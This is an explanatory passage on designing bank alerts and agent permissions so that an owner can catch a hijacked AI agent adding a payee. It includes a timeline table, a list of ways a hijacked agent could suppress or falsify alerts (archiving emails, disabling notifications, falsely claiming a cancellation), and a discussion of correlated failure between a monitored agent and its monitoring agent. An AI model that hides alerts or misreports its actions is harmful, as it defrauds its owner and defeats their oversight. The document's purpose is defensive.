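Suppose an agent can read its owner's email and make payments from their bank account. An attacker hijacks the agent and uses it to send the bank a request at 9 pm on Monday to add a payee. The bank has a 24-hour delay that expires on its own.

In the weak design, the agent uses the owner's bank login and the bank sends alerts by email. In the sound design, the agent has a separate login with limited permissions, and the bank sends alerts to its app on the owner's phone, which the agent can't access.

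| Time | Weak design | Sound design |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 9:00 pm | The bank records a request from the owner | The bank records a request from the owner's agent |
| 9:01 pm | The bank emails the owner, and the agent archives the email | The app shows the new account number, the deadline and the fact that the agent made the request |
| Tuesday, 8:00 am | The agent's morning summary doesn't mention the payee | The bank sends a second notification, and the owner reads it |
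| 8:05 am | The owner knows nothing about the request | The owner presses "Stop", and the bank cancels the request and revokes the agent's login |
| 9:00 pm | The payee becomes active, and the agent sends the money | Nothing happens |

The sound design can still fail if the owner doesn't look at their phone in time. With the earlier example figures for a one-day delay, the sound design would stop 51% of such attacks, while the weak design would stop them only by chance.

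Breaking any one of the rules could undo the sound design:

- If the agent's software sent the alert, a hijacked agent could leave it unsent.
- If the alert used the agent's description, the owner might read about a routine update to an existing supplier.
- If the agent were signed in to the bank's app, it could dismiss the notification.
- If its login allowed changes to the notification settings, it could turn off alerts before making the request.
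- If the owner had to ask the agent to cancel, the agent could reply that it had done so and leave the request in place.

Sending the alert by a route the agent cannot touch adds little work when the request is genuine. The owner recognizes the payee they asked for and ignores the alert, and the payee becomes active the next evening.

### When the agent controls the whole device

When an agent controls a computer's screen, mouse and keyboard, its owner can't rely on any alert or approval screen on that computer, however carefully the bank has worded it. Weng considers a trusted path weakest in a text window on a shared machine and strongest on a separate channel. For most owners, that channel is their phone.

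The phone has to be properly separate from the computer, though. Many people also read their text messages on their computer, and deleting a message there may delete it from the phone. An owner whose agent controls the computer should turn off this syncing, or use a bank that sends alerts through its own app.

An owner whose agent controls their phone is harder to protect, because app notifications, texts, calls and email all arrive there. Asking for a fingerprint doesn't solve the problem, because it shows that the owner was present but not that the information on the screen was accurate.

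The remaining options are slower or less convenient. The bank could send the alert to a tablet that the agent doesn't control, or to a trusted contact. It could send a letter, but only if the delay is much longer than 24 hours. It could also hold large payments until the customer approves them on a card reader with its own screen. If none of these options is available, the bank shouldn't let the agent add payees.

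Owners can avoid much of this by not giving an agent control of the device that receives their alerts. If an agent has to use phone apps, the owner can give it a spare phone signed in only to the accounts it needs.

### When two agents share the same credentials

An owner might set up a second agent to watch the first. If both use the same mailbox login, the first can delete an alert before the second reads it. If both use the same bank login, the bank can't tell from its records which agent made a request, and revoking the login also shuts out the watching agent.

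Even with separate logins, the two agents may fail together. If each agent is hijacked in 30% of attacks, and these failures are independent, both fail in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of attacks. But if they run on the same model and read the same emails, a message that hijacks one may well hijack the other, and the share of attacks in which both fail could be close to 30%.

The second agent should have its own login and read the bank's list of pending actions instead of the owner's inbox. It needs permission only to read that list and pause a request. The owner should still receive a direct alert.

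The owner must also be able to revoke each agent separately, or all at once if it isn't clear which is responsible. Revoking an agent should end any access it has passed on to other agents. The current version of AP2 doesn't cover this kind of delegation, so a bank that allows it has to keep its own record of which agent received access from which. Without that record, an owner could shut off the agent named in the alert while another keeps acting with the same permissions.
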